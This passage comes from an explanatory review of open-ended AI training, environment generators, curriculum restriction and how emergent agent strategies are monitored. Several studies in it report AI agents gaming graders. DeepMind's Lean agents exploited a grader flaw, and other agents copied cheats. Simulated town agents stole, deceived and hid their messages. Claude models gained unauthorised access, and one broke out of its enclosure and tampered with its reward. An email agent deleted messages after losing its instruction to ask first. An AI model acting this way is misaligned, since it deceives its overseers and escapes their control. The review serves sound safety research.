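| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions | Set format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
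| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

For the set format, changing the thresholds alone could move the onset by 142 steps, because this hack spread slowly. The format was probably hard for the model to produce, since it succeeded only 66 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for it directly, against at least 95 per cent for the other features. In the other five runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps of onset, so a designer who checked only every 100 steps could miss much of the rise.

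The detection agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed the shortcut, counted how often it appeared and narrowed down when it began. The best version misdated the start by an average of 20 steps, and the set format accounted for two thirds of the error. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which judged each training step in isolation, missed three of the six runs, and giving them the scores did not help. This makes sense, because an answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless on its own but suspicious when most answers end that way and earlier ones did not.

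The agent worked from training logs that included answers from long after the onset of hacking. A live monitor would have to wait for such answers to accumulate before it could make the same comparison. All six scored runs contained hacking, so the results do not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The score on PRIME's questions might give an earlier warning, since it rose before sustained hacking began.

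### One exploit among 100 agents

In those runs, behaviour changed because training changed the model. Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another through messages and shared files. Google DeepMind observed this in 2026, when it asked 100 agents based on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agents could use a public board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating. Each problem belonged permanently to the first agent whose proof the grader accepted.

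The agents had honestly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes when one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the grader blocked four Lean commands but let agents redefine the symbols in a theorem. An agent could therefore leave a conjecture's text unchanged but make its meaning trivially true. The system automatically added each accepted proof to the library, where other agents studied the trick and copied it. Within about 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

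About 9 per cent of the agents exploited the flaw readily, and another 5 per cent did so after initially following the rules. A further 24 per cent noticed the cheating and objected, although nobody had told them to look for it. The remaining 62 per cent never noticed. One of the objectors, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test, warned the other agents on the public board, filed a bug report and left the simulation. Others proposed better checks or asked the organisers to reopen the problems. The objectors could not remove a false proof or block another agent, and nobody read their reports until the run ended. The Next Web reports that the same pattern appeared in independent runs.

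Someone who watched only the number of solved problems might have mistaken the exploit for a breakthrough, because the success rate roughly doubled just as the agents reached the problems they had failed to solve for longest. A small sample of the agents' records would have been more useful. If a reviewer had picked ten of the 100 agents at random, the chance of missing all 14 cheats would have been about 20 per cent, and the chance of picking neither a cheat nor an objector only 0.6 per cent. The objectors made the exploit much easier to find, which supports the researchers' advice to keep communication between agents open and monitored instead of cutting it off.

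### What makes cheating spread

DeepMind's study can't separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the pressure of the race for problems. Vaid tested exposure directly in 17 experiments with released models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could report the fault or break the rules by writing code to fit the faulty test. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The models differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

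Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest only 2 per cent. Designers could watch for such a gap in a working system, since the two groups would differ little if each agent had invented the cheat independently. They would need to allow for other causes, because in another experiment agents that merely saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14 per cent of the time, compared with none of those that saw no earlier work. The cheating in the networks did not carry over to a second problem, on which none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

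### A company's simulated towns

Emergence World offers weaker evidence about how agents influence one another. Its creator, Emergence, sells AI agent systems to businesses. Akkil and colleagues ran four towns of ten agents, each town using a different model, and a fifth town that mixed the four models. Every town's rules forbade theft, violence and arson. The Claude agents committed none of these crimes. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports 683 crimes by the ten Gemini agents. All ten Grok agents were dead within four days. The towns were clearly diverging within the first week, which suggests that early observation could give useful warning.

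The company put most emphasis on the mixed town. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* relays the company's claim that Claude agents which had behaved well among themselves turned to intimidation and theft there. But the two Claude agents in that town committed only three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, which is too few to establish a change. The Grok agents changed much more, with violations falling from 4.6 per cent of their actions to 0.4 per cent. The published figures also come from one representative run of each town, and the computer scientist Adrian Kosowski, quoted in Live Science, warned against "overinterpreting single runs".

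The study's most useful lesson for monitoring is that monitors can be unreliable. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag deception, then checked its flags against the simulation's records. The records confirmed only 12 of 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. Some of the false alarms were true reports of another agent's crimes, so a designer who punished flagged agents would have punished some for accurately reporting crimes. Counting only crimes would have made the Claude town look safe, since it had none, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent there begged for credits while pretending to have none.

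A second simulation followed in September 2026. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that, according to Emergence, the agents tried to hide their activities and developed a language that observers found hard to understand. If independent researchers confirm this, it would be a problem for any monitor that relies on reading the agents' messages.

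In both the DeepMind study and the Emergence towns, behaviour spread without the models being retrained. The agents influenced one another through messages, memories and shared records, so a designer who compared the models before and after would have found no difference.

### Time to stop

None of these signals can reveal a strategy before some agent has tried it, but watching for them gives designers time to stop a behaviour while it is still spreading. How useful that time is depends on how quickly they can act. During training, they can halt the run, return to a version saved before the onset and close the loophole, since the behaviour may well return if the loophole stays open. With a group of agents already at work, they may have only minutes. Prover-rho described the flaw in a bug report, but this could not help while nobody was reading the reports.

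Detecting a behaviour is also not always enough to stop it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 20 per cent of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat had already been marked as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

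Monitoring helps with later forecasts by revealing strategies that forecasters can then name and count. Monitors built around known strategies can miss new ones, which is one reason for proposals to let oversight adapt along with the agents. But if the first instance of a new strategy does irreversible harm, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even a perfect monitor would detect it too late, and only a limit set beforehand could have prevented the harm.

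## Can restricting the environment generator keep out unwanted strategies?

Restricting the program that generates training tasks gives less protection against harmful strategies than it seems to. To get a robot that never climbs, for example, designers could exclude every task that requires climbing. But an agent can learn the same skill from many different tasks, and most generators don't select tasks by the skills they teach. Removing the objects or actions that a strategy needs is more reliable, but it also removes useful strategies.

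### How generators choose tasks

The simplest generator arranges each environment at random. In a maze, random walls seldom form the long corridors and dead ends that make navigation hard. A generator can instead look for the environments where the agent scores lowest, but the lowest scores come from mazes with no route to the goal, which teach the agent nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed choosing environments with high regret. This is the paper that introduced PAIRED, the method with an antagonist and a protagonist. Both agents attempt each environment several times, and the generator's reward is an estimate of regret:

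regret ≈ antagonist's highest score − protagonist's average score

If the antagonist scores 7, 9 and 10 and the protagonist scores 3, 4 and 5, the estimate is 10 − 4 = 6. In a maze with no route to the goal, both agents score 0, so the generator gets no reward for proposing it.

Suppose a generator can offer four levels to a simulated warehouse robot that has to fetch a parcel:

| Level | Best possible score | Robot's score | Regret |
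|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Low fence | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High shelf | 12 | 3 | 9 |

A generator that minimises the score would select the sealed room, while one that maximises regret would select the high shelf, or the low fence if the designer forbade the shelf.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that minimising the worst regret selects a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that success always earns clearly more than failure. The theorem does not specify how the agent succeeds.

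Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain that regret can stay high even when the agent can't improve. If an agent that sees only part of a maze can never average more than 0.7 out of a possible 1, its regret never falls below 0.3, and the generator may keep choosing that maze after the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Some later methods instead score environments by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

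In POET, an older method, obstacle courses evolve alongside the simulated walkers that train on them. POET tests all the walkers on each new course and discards courses according to a score threshold that the designer sets. OMNI uses a language model to pick out the interesting tasks from those an agent could learn from. A designer could also prompt the model to reject dangerous tasks, though it would probably make mistakes like those of the model judges described earlier.

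In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them, without any outside examples. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. If the solver succeeds in a share r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved seven times earns 0.125. (Learnability would give both tasks the same score, 0.11.) The formula therefore gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Designers probably know least about how the solver will succeed on such tasks.

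Apart from OMNI's judgement of how interesting a task is, all these scores depend only on how well agents do. The generator treats two tasks with the same scores alike, even if one teaches a skill the designer wants to keep out.

### Forbidding a task without forbidding the skill

Suppose the designer forbids the high shelf because the robot can reach it only by climbing on a box. The generator then offers the low fence. A robot that walks around through a distant gate scores 9, and one that pushes a box up to the fence and climbs over scores 10. The robot soon learns to use the gate, and its regret falls from 6 to 1. That is still higher than its regret on the open floor and in the sealed room, which is 0, so the generator keeps offering the fence until the robot learns to climb.

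The designer could instead measure regret against the best score possible without climbing, which is 9. Once the robot used the gate, the generator would no longer be rewarded for producing the fence. PAIRED uses the antagonist's score as the best score, so the antagonist would also have to be barred from climbing. Even then, the robot would earn an extra point for climbing whenever it trained on the fence.

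Banning similar levels as well may not be enough. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, arrange environments in a graph where each arrow leads to a slightly harder one, such as the same maze with one more obstacle. Their analysis assumes that training on one environment can teach an agent to master others up to t steps away. Such transfer saves effort in ordinary training, but a designer who wanted to stop an agent from mastering one maze would have to remove every maze within t steps of it, without knowing t. If a maze has 100 cells that can each be open or blocked, 100 other mazes differ from it in one cell, 4,950 in two and 161,700 in three.

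Experiments confirm that agents can learn to do more than their training tasks require. In *It Takes Four to Tango*, Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) let their generators propose goals only within one region, such as a range of target positions for a ball. On goals outside that region, their method did better than the alternatives they tried. The researchers wanted this result, and the goals outside the region required the same broad kinds of movement. Absolute Zero trained its models only on programming tasks, yet average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for one seven-billion-parameter model and 15.2 for another.

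A robot can also combine skills it learned in different levels. It might learn to push boxes in one level and to step onto low platforms in another, without ever seeing a fence. If it later meets a fence with a box nearby, it already has the skills to push the box against the fence and climb over. It may never do this, since no training level rewarded the combination, but a designer who checks levels one at a time can't rule it out. Checking every combination would be much more work, since 20 skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Even a single level can be hard to check, as box surfing showed.

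### Taking away objects and actions

A strategy can't emerge if the agent lacks something the strategy requires. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) make this point about pursuit games in *MatrixWorld*, where they note that no new use of tools will appear in a game without tools. *MatrixWorld* is a simple grid game for studying pursuit and evasion, with collision rules built into the software. When two agents try to enter the same cell, the designer can have them disappear, survive together or bounce back to where they were. If pursuers always bounce back, no two of them will ever share a cell, whatever policies they have learned, so the rule is a strict bound within the game.

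The bound depends on the software being correct. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that simulators can handle collisions in a biased way, because agents are supposed to move simultaneously but the code has to resolve conflicts between their moves. A bound in a simulator also may not hold outside it. Drones that bounce harmlessly off each other in training have little reason to learn to keep apart, and real drones would crash. Sun and colleagues recommend a rule that removes both drones after a collision. Collisions are still possible in the game under this rule, but the agents can learn to avoid them.

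Removing objects can greatly reduce what agents learn to do. Removing boxes from hide-and-seek would have prevented box surfing, but it would also have prevented agents from building forts. A designer who had thought of surfing could have made a much smaller change by stopping agents from moving themselves while standing on a box.

Designers can also be wrong about which actions are available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment had been left connected. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. These were tests rather than training runs, but a training environment with the same fault would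 also allow actions that its designers believed impossible.

### Narrowing the generator's choices

A PAIRED generator can change only the settings the designer leaves open, such as the positions of walls and the goal in a maze. The designer can therefore easily exclude a class of environments by fixing a setting.

Hide-and-seek provides some evidence that restricting the environment can remove strategies, since surfing and the other later stages did not appear in the simplest versions that Baker and colleagues tried. But useful skills were also missing, and in some of those versions the hiders learned a different strategy instead. A designer who simplifies an environment to keep out one strategy should therefore check for new ones.

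Some kinds of structure seem not to reduce capability. Liu and Chen found that following a designer's order of environments improved generalisation in mazes and in a simulated walking task, compared with several methods that made less use of such an order. Their method changes when the agent meets each environment but excludes none, so this is only indirect evidence about restrictions. The curricula that researchers chose with SimHack also delayed reward hacking without reducing the share of correct code before the hacking began.

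Designers can steer a language model that invents tasks by giving it examples to follow. Yu and colleagues had models invent 1,000 questions with and without a set of 175 sample instructions, and used the Vendi score to estimate how many distinct kinds of question each collection contained. All four ways of using the samples moved the new questions closer to them. The samples scored 20.0, and questions written with the whole set as a guide scored 29.1, compared with 12.0 for the most varied of the models that worked without samples. Examples can therefore both steer a generator and make its questions more varied, but they do not bound it, because the model can still invent a question unlike any of the samples.

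Proofs about environment design don't provide a bound on strategies either. Monette and colleagues proved that one version of it converges. Their generator gives each level i on a fixed, finite list a probability yᵢ, and chooses these probabilities to maximise:

Σ yᵢ · regretᵢ + α · H(y)

H(y) measures how evenly the generator spreads its choices, and α sets its weight. If the generator adapts much faster than the agent, training finds a policy that small changes to the network can barely improve against the generator's best reply. The upper bound on the number of training steps this takes grows as fast as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the remaining room for improvement, so halving ε can multiply the bound by 16.

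The proof doesn't show which strategies this policy uses. It also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action, and the generator every level, with some minimum probability, so a designer would have to delete forbidden actions and levels before training begins. The practical version usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones and can use learnability instead of regret. These changes often improved results, but the guarantee no longer applies.

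### Filtering the proposed tasks

Absolute Zero checks each proposed task before training on it. It runs the code in Python and rejects code that has errors, is unsafe to run or gives different outputs on different runs. These checks protect the computer and ensure that each task has a definite answer, but they do not limit how the model reasons while solving it. Zhao and colleagues report that the version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". In an example quoted by Yu and colleagues, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

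One such passage is not evidence that the model would act on this aim, and it doesn't show whether self-play produced the reasoning or the original model was already prone to it. But the system's tasks were all about small programs, so a reviewer who read only the tasks would probably have seen no sign of this reasoning. Yu and colleagues suggest penalising only the unsafe steps in the reasoning. They haven't tested this, and such penalties can teach a model to hide its reasoning, as the earlier discussion of monitors showed.

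Even an accurate filter may let through enough tasks to teach an unwanted strategy. Suppose 1 per cent of a million proposed tasks would teach it, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those. Of the 10,000 bad tasks, 100 remain, or about 0.01 per cent of the tasks that pass. If the generator then keeps the 1,000 tasks with the highest regret, and the agent has most left to learn from the bad ones, all 100 could be among them and make up 10 per cent of the curriculum. Judging by the puzzle experiments described earlier, that could be enough to teach the strategy.

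A stricter filter would let fewer bad tasks through but reject more harmless ones. Rejecting 20 per cent of the harmless tasks might hardly matter if the generator can easily write more, but it would matter much more if the rejected tasks were the only ones that taught some useful skill.

### Penalising what the agent does

Instead of restricting tasks, designers can restrict behaviour. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, did this on a real four-legged robot. Their method, URSA, has the robot learn many different ways of walking from about five hours of its own experience. The designer first defines a set of safe states, such as those in which the robot is upright, and a cost c that is positive only outside that set. For every skill, training then tries to keep the expected total of future costs at or below zero:

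C = average of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ 0

Here c₀ is the current cost, c₁ is the cost one step later, and so on. Because γ is slightly less than 1, later costs count for less. As the risk of breaking this limit grows, training gives more weight to safety and less to speed or variety. URSA also adds a way of moving to its collection only if the robot was in a safe state at the time.

This limit is weaker than a rule that the robot must never fall, because it applies to an average, which the robot has to estimate from experience. If safe states have a negative cost, they can also offset unsafe ones. With a cost of −0.1 for each safe step and 1 for each step on the ground, ten safe steps offset one step on the ground (ignoring γ). A designer can prevent this by giving safe states a cost of zero. Either way, the robot may have to fall before it can learn which movements lead to falls.

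URSA still found a wide range of gaits, covering about four times as many combinations of joint angles as the gaits from the two methods it was compared with. It also did best in three of five tests with real damage, such as a disabled leg. The main results measure variety and recovery but not how often the robot fell, and no comparison tests URSA without the safety limit. They therefore show that safety limits and variety can coexist, but not how much the limit reduced variety or how many falls it prevented. Grillotti and colleagues note that a person still had to return the robot to its training area when it left, and suggest that future versions could learn safety limits from data. The present limit covers only what its designers thought to define, so a robot that stays upright could still walk into somebody.

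Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, used human preferences for cases where designers can't write down every safe state. A judge compares pairs of short recordings, and a network learns a score that predicts the judge's choices. Their method, HaSD, adds this score to a reward for variety:

reward = variety + α · preference score

A larger α gives more weight to the judge and usually produces less variety. In one test, the researchers used the learned skills to steer an agent to random goals in a room with four hazardous areas, without telling the agent where the hazards were:

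| Training method | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variety only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Variety and preferences together (HaSD) | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD cut the safety cost by 44 per cent and reached almost as many goals. The method that put preferences first cut it by 68 per cent but failed to reach nearly a third of the goals. No method kept the agent out of the hazards completely, so preferences made unwanted behaviour rarer but did not bound it. HaSD also begins by training for variety alone, because the judge can learn little from early recordings. During that period the agent is free to try anything, which would be unacceptable if a single mistake could do serious harm.

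HaSD also needs a fair amount of feedback. With only 40 comparisons, its skills matched the judge's preferences about as poorly as skills learned without feedback. Hussonnois and colleagues mostly used a formula in place of a human judge. When they supplied 1,400 judgements themselves, which took an hour, the results were similar but noisier. That is a modest effort, but it was for a flat room with four hazards, and they expect feedback to be a greater problem when the agent trains for a long time and can behave in many more ways.

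### Finding good solutions without trying bad ones

URSA and HaSD both learn partly from behaviour that designers would prefer to avoid. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for what they call selective discovery, the stricter aim of finding wanted solutions without ever evaluating a forbidden one. A quality-diversity search would keep an archive divided into niches, each for a different kind of solution, and would receive lists of wanted and forbidden niches. It would have to find excellent solutions for all the wanted niches without ever discovering a good solution for a forbidden one, and could steer only by choosing which stored solutions to copy and vary. In a simpler version, a program would collect as many new robot policies as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall.

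Ecoffet and colleagues described the benchmark but did not run it. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100,000 tests without a forbidden solution, the program would have to keep the risk in each test to about one in two million or less. It would therefore need to predict very reliably what a candidate will do before testing it, which is itself a forecast of strategies.

The benchmark could also measure how much a ban hinders the search for wanted strategies. A search often reaches a good solution by varying a mediocre one of a different kind, so forbidding some niches may keep it from reaching others. Researchers could compare how many wanted niches the program fills with and without the forbidden list. They could also test whether it helps to avoid niches that resemble forbidden ones, as Ecoffet and colleagues suggest.

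A ban that works in simulation may still fail on a real robot. Ecoffet and colleagues propose an easy test for such failures, in which researchers train agents in one simulator and try them in another with more realistic physics, or change some physical constants. Designers could use the same test to see whether a forbidden behaviour reappears when, for example, the floor is more slippery.

### When loopholes outpace repairs

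People can review environments or agents' behaviour during training, but their time is limited. Ecoffet and colleagues warned in 2020 that relying on human input could make open-ended search too expensive. Anthropic's account of its own training, published in August 2026, describes how quickly this can become a problem at a large company.

In February, Anthropic's staff noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and staff could not filter or fix reward hacks and faulty settings as fast as they appeared. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about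 a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and returned them to use only after repairs.

The problem recurred on a smaller scale. The monitors missed some faulty environments, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left other faulty environments in training for longer. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Anthropic's environments have human owners, so this is not direct evidence about a program that generates environments. But such a program could produce them even faster, and human review would still be a bottleneck.

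A generator might also favour faulty tasks, such as those an agent can't solve honestly but can occasionally pass by cheating. In PAIRED, if the antagonist cheats and scores 10 while the protagonist fails and scores 0, the estimated regret is 10. In Absolute Zero, a task that the solver passes once in eight attempts by cheating earns the proposer 0.875. In both cases, the loophole makes an impossible task look excellent for learning. Anthropic names environments that a model can't solve without cheating as one of the kinds that contribute most to misaligned behaviour. Checking that an honest solution exists would remove many of these tasks, but it would take a lot of work for hard problems and would also remove tasks that nobody yet knows how to solve.

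Designers may not need to close every loophole if they catch enough attempts to use them. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1 when it goes unnoticed and −L when a monitor catches it, which happens with probability q. On a task that the agent can't solve honestly, hacking has a positive expected reward whenever q is below 1/(1 + L). If the monitor only cancels the reward, so that L is 0, it has to catch every hack to remove the incentive. With L = 1 it has to catch at least half of them, and with L = 4 at least a fifth. This calculation assumes that the agent can't tell where the monitor is weak. If it can, it may learn to cheat only there. Anthropic adjusted its training monitor to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

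To test what happens when faulty environments stay in training, the company also trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated security tests, this model broke out of its enclosure and attacked other systems. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the security tests. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so no real systems were at risk. Anthropic does not claim that faulty environments are the only cause of such behaviour, but the experiment is strong evidence that what a model learns from loopholes in its tasks can spread to very different situations.

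Of these studies, it also comes closest to testing restriction directly, because it compares models with and without a set of bad environments. None of the others runs the same generator with and without a ban and then tests both agents for the forbidden skill. Without such a test, designers can't tell how much protection a ban provides or how much capability it sacrifices.

The time lost to a complete stop is easier to see. After the security incidents in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, like Anthropic, had identified its training environments as a source of the problem. By the end of August, most of Anthropic's training had resumed, but some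 high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor.

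## Does the value of open-ended learning depend on its being unpredictable?

A ban on certain tasks or actions can remove useful strategies along with harmful ones. Some researchers think this loss is larger than it looks, because the most valuable strategies may be ones that no designer would have known to ask for. They want to build open-ended systems, whose products keep surprising an observer who can still learn from them. The usual definition of open-endedness allows some predictability, so a good forecast would not necessarily make such a system worthless, but much depends on how far ahead a designer needs to predict.

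### Surprising to whom?

Several later papers use a definition from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system makes a sequence of products, such as the policies that a self-play program saves or the levels that an environment generator proposes. An observer who has seen the first t products tries to predict product number s. Let L(t, s) be the observer's average error, or loss. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

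- Novelty: for every t and every s > t, there is a later product s′ > s with L(t, s′) > L(t, s).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < s, L(t′, s) < L(t, s).

Novelty means that for an observer who stops learning at time t, there is always a still later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction of any given later product.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a television that shows random noise. A viewer soon learns how the noise behaves, after which no picture is harder to predict than any other, so the noise is not novel. If somebody keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, each change surprises the viewer, but the viewer can't use the old channels to predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

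They count AlphaGo, DeepMind's early Go program, as open-ended for human players. During training it found moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. People improved by studying its play, but it went on to find policies that beat even those who had studied its earlier ones. A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, another DeepMind agent, trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world, and its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month. *ROTATE* (2025) applies the definition to a method that uses regret to train an agent to work with unfamiliar partners.

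A system can be open-ended and still stay within a strict bound, as AlphaGo does by never making an illegal move. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what the observer chooses to predict, because the prediction loss covers only those features. Suppose a program without network access keeps proving new theorems. It is open-ended for a mathematician who may fail for years to predict the next theorem, but a security officer who only has to predict whether it will contact an outside computer can always correctly answer no.

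When a product's useful features are separate from its dangerous ones, a designer can leave the useful features open and fix the dangerous ones in advance. This isn't possible for a product such as a recipe for a new pathogen, because discovering it is itself dangerous.

### Why leave the goal open?

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that aiming directly at an ambitious goal can prevent people from reaching it, because the stepping stones that lead there often look nothing like it. POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside simulated walkers, provides an example. It periodically moves walkers between courses, and some eventually solved courses that direct training could not solve.

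Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, applied this thinking to artificial intelligence as a whole. Researchers would build an algorithm that produces a general AI, partly by generating its own learning environments, instead of designing the AI by hand. Clune's precedent is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. Evolution is only one precedent and took billions of years, but Clune thinks this route might be the fastest. The paper also discusses safety concerns specific to this approach.

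Hughes and colleagues make a stronger claim, that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep surprising an observer who has learned what the dataset contains, so they think a superhuman AI would have to form and test hypotheses, as scientists do. This is a good argument about systems meant to make discoveries, but it is weaker for superhuman AI in general, since a system could do every existing task better than any person and then produce nothing new.

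*Hyperagents* (2026) tests how much exploration contributes. Its program rewrites its own code, including the part that decides how to rewrite it, and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. The median test score over five runs was 0.710 for predicting which research papers conferences would accept, and 0.372 for designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Without the archive, the scores were 0.0 and 0.116, though they varied widely between runs. The program without an archive always had to build on its latest version, even if it was worse than the one before. The archive clearly helped, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of being able to undo a mistake.

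None of this makes unpredictability valuable in itself. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce new and learnable policies for ever without getting any better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent has to know to earn a given reward ρ:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the average reward is at least ρ

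Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I(θ; A) is the amount of information about θ that the choice of action reflects. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which B grows in proportion to time. An environment with only n possible actions is not open-ended in this sense, because choosing one of them never takes more than log n units of information.

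Their example of an environment that passes amounts to an endless row of switches. Turning on a switch changes the reward by an unknown amount, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 16 per cent of the switches therefore increase the reward, and an agent can always do better by finding more of them.

A designer could calculate before training that an agent which has learned the exact value of 1,000 switches will leave about 159 on and earn about 83 points, usually to within about 16 points. But the designer couldn't name any particular switch that will be on. An agent can discover only what its designers don't already know, but they may still be able to forecast how much it will gain and limit what it does as it learns.

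### Incentives at one remove

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension between creativity and control, which they attribute to designers' indirect influence over open-ended search. In ordinary training, designers usually translate their goal into a reward fairly directly. In open-ended search, they set up incentives and hope for a good result, much as a government regulates an economy. The resulting agents may develop drives of their own.

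Biological evolution favours survival and reproduction, and it gave people hunger because eating helped their ancestors survive. Hunger now contributes to obesity because food is plentiful. Yet Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, comes from pursuing ends other than reproduction. A designer who forced agents to follow their original incentive exactly might therefore lose what made the search worthwhile. But agents that depart from the incentive could develop worse aims as easily as better ones.

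Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which probably slows progress a lot. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement, and they offer few firm recommendations for open-ended AI.

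Their examples from biology include a success and a failure. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The breeders could look at each generation before choosing the parents of the next, so they never needed to predict the thirtieth generation from the first. The people who released the toads relied on a single forecast and could not take the toads back.

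### Safety judgements that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They adopt the definition above and conclude that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. A safety test today may therefore reveal little about what such a system will produce later.

They express this idea with an estimate of risk. Let R(t, s) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from product s, and let ε be the most harm they will accept. The judgement fails to last if R(t, s) ≤ ε for one product but R(t, s*) > ε for a later product s*. Because the observer makes both estimates at time t, they already know that the later product is too risky and can put an expiry date on their approval. It is more worrying if both estimates are low and the second turns out to be wrong. Novelty alone doesn't imply either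 case, since a product can be hard to predict but harmless.

Approval of an agent can become outdated even when nobody has changed the agent's goal. Sheth and colleagues cite an agent that was handling a user's email and had been told to ask before acting. It lost that instruction when it condensed its memory to save space, then began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that update their own memory, tools or networks, reports that an agent can become less safe in tests after experience with harmless tasks.

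Sheth and colleagues therefore want oversight that adapts. Lightweight monitors would screen everything the system produces and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. Other overseers would keep learning alongside the system, and might be open-ended themselves. But a learning overseer can also develop unexpected faults, so it would need oversight too. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists exploiting evaluators among the known ways such arrangements fail, and acknowledges that it offers no concrete safeguards. Sheth and colleagues describe their proposals as directions for research, not complete solutions.

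They also suggest limiting how much more complex each product may be than the last. This gives reviewers time to keep up but does not limit how complex the products eventually become. If each product may be 1 per cent more complex than the one before, the hundredth step allows 2.7 times the original complexity and the five-hundredth about 145 times. Another proposal is to let the system explore only close to behaviour known to be safe. The system will probably run out of new things to do if the set of safe behaviour stays fixed, but if the set grows with every approved product, safety depends on each approval being right.

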